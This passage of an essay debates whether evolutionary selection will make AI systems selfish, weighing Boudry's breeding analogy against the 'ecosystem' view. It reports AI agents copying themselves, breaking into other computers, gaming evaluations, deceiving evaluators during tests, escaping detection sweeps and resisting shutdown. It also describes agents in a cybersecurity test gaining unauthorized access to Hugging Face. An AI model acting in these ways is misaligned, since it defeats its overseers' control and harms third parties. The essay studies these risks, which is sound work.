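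AI developers often test models the way the commercial breeders tested hens, one at a time and with individual scores, and then put them to work among people and other agents. An agent might finish its own work faster by using up shared computing power or leaving errors for others to fix, which would raise its score but lower the whole group's output. Muir's remedy would be to have several agents work together and select them by how well the whole group does, including the people in it.

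### The exchange over breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated AIs and feral ones, which would reproduce outside human control. Both sides agree that feral AIs would be dangerous, but Müller and colleagues think AI research is already moving in that direction.

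They also doubt that farm animals are a good guide to AI. Farmers have selected for milk, meat and wool, which have little to do with whether they can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

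Boudry answered in a short commentary in PNAS. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a good reason to think that ability does not automatically bring a wish to escape, but a weaker reason to think that more capable AIs will remain easy to control, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent may be able to write software and persuade people.

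Müller and colleagues also argue that control over AI is too scattered to count as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and the platforms that use it may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that domestication has usually been scattered. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and because they wanted different things, they produced different breeds rather than a single aggressive type. But breeders with different aims can still favour the same trait. Spammers, fraudsters and propagandists, for example, all benefit from AI that can evade filters. Boudry attributes such harms to the intentions of the people doing the selecting, as with addictive cigarettes, but the harms are just as large even if he is right.

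The two sides also classify the same systems differently. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging towards an ecosystem, while Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

### What breeders cannot see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, they say, people will inevitably have to evaluate them by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, largely concedes this but answers that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Such breeding did not always go well, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant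 gene.

The risk is greater with AI because a fault the developer misses is present in every copy of the model, whereas a breeder who misjudges a puppy has one dangerous dog. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Developers can correct faults that show up as many small failures, but they may not get the chance if a single failure is catastrophic.

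An AI that understands how people are evaluating it could also behave well only during the tests. Boudry and Friederich find this objection close to circular, because an agent that hides its selfish motives must already have them. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They are right that deception by a selfish agent cannot explain how selfishness began. But selection can start without a motive, as long as some variants happen to mislead evaluators more than others do. In Harris's model, deception spreads along with capability wherever it raises the computing power that people allocate. Boudry notes that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. This reduces the kinds of deception they can detect but may leave other kinds in place.

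### When AIs would go feral

AI systems have reportedly copied themselves without anyone telling them to, sometimes by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues regard this as a step towards an ecosystem but say it is not yet a consequence of evolution. For evolution to begin, the copies would also need heritable differences that affect how many further copies they make.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to this point. They propose checking for five properties:

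- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has some way of changing them, such as rewriting its code or merging with another model.
- Something rewards some versions over others, whether test scores, sales or success in avoiding detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

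Many AI agents already have several of these properties. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of descent and prohibit agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. Their proposal makes the dispute easier to settle, because people can check whether a system has all five properties without first agreeing whether it is domesticated.

Once AIs were evolving outside human control, attempts to remove them could leave survivors that are harder to remove. For example, ten of a million rogue copies might be able to evade a detection program that deletes 99.9 per cent of the others in each sweep. The first sweep would leave the ten evaders and about 1,000 ordinary copies, and the second would leave the evaders and about one ordinary copy. If the evaders then multiplied, nearly the whole population would be able to evade the program. Bacteria become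 resistant to antibiotics in the same way.

Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks that AIs will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not destroyed computing. Humans did drive many large animals to extinction, but Boudry argues that those animals had nothing comparable to human intelligence to defend them, whereas people could use domesticated AIs to hunt the feral ones. This argument assumes that the domesticated AIs remain loyal and are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

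Boudry and Friederich add that a highly intelligent AI that escaped human control might plan its own successors, so its evolution would not be blind even without human breeders. That weakens the comparison with wild animals but offers people little comfort, because the AI would be selecting for its own purposes.

### Do machines lack the drive to dominate?

A different objection to Hendrycks is that AIs will not seek power because they have no history that would make them want it. Zador and LeCun argued this in 2019. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), writing that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not determine those goals. On this view, humans combine intelligence with a desire for dominance because their ancestors competed to survive and to win mates, which machines did not do.

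Competition for mates explains some of the behaviour that people fear in AI. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. He cites an estimate that this causes a quarter of cub deaths. Machines have no mates, so nothing would select for killing a rival's young or fighting over females. If a desire for status evolved mainly through contests over mates, we have less reason to expect it in machines.

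Organisms that never compete for mates can still be ruthless. Some strains of *E. coli* release toxins that kill competing strains. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects, which helps it spread. Selfishness has also evolved in software. In Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, and others then evolved to exploit the parasites. None of this behaviour requires a desire for status, so the lack of sexual selection removes only one of the routes to harmful behaviour.

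The other half of the objection, that AIs have not competed to survive, is true of most AI systems so far. But an AI might seek power without any evolved desire for it, because power is useful for achieving most goals. This is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it does not value its own survival. *The Selfish Machine* quotes Stephen Omohundro's prediction that AIs will have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

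In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim for certain simple environments. Suppose a robot can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best for the robot's goal, staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. This assumes that all goals are equally likely, but developers do not pick goals at random, and they can try to train a robot to let people switch it off. The result therefore shows why avoiding shutdown would be useful for most possible goals, but not that most actual AIs will avoid it.

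Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry explains that animals have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, whereas an AI's goals are narrow, temporary and specific to a task. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that many AI systems are loose collections of models that start up for one job and then stop. This is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI will want to survive.

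A narrow, temporary goal can still cause serious trouble. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. The agents had never competed for mates or struggled to survive in the wild, and nothing in METR's finding suggests a wish to dominate anyone. They gained unauthorized access because it seemed useful for a task people gave them.

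The inference from selection to selfish, dominance-seeking agents therefore fails when people control which AIs get copied and select against harmful behaviour, including harm to others that an AI's own score would not reflect. The lack of sexual selection does not explain this failure, since asexual organisms exploit each other too, and neither does directed variation, since breeders made foxes tame without it. Where AIs reproduce with heritable differences and nobody controls which of them spread, the inference is much stronger, and biology should lead us to expect selfish behaviour. But even complete human control over copying would not guarantee safe AI, because an agent can seek power to accomplish its task without any selection for selfishness.
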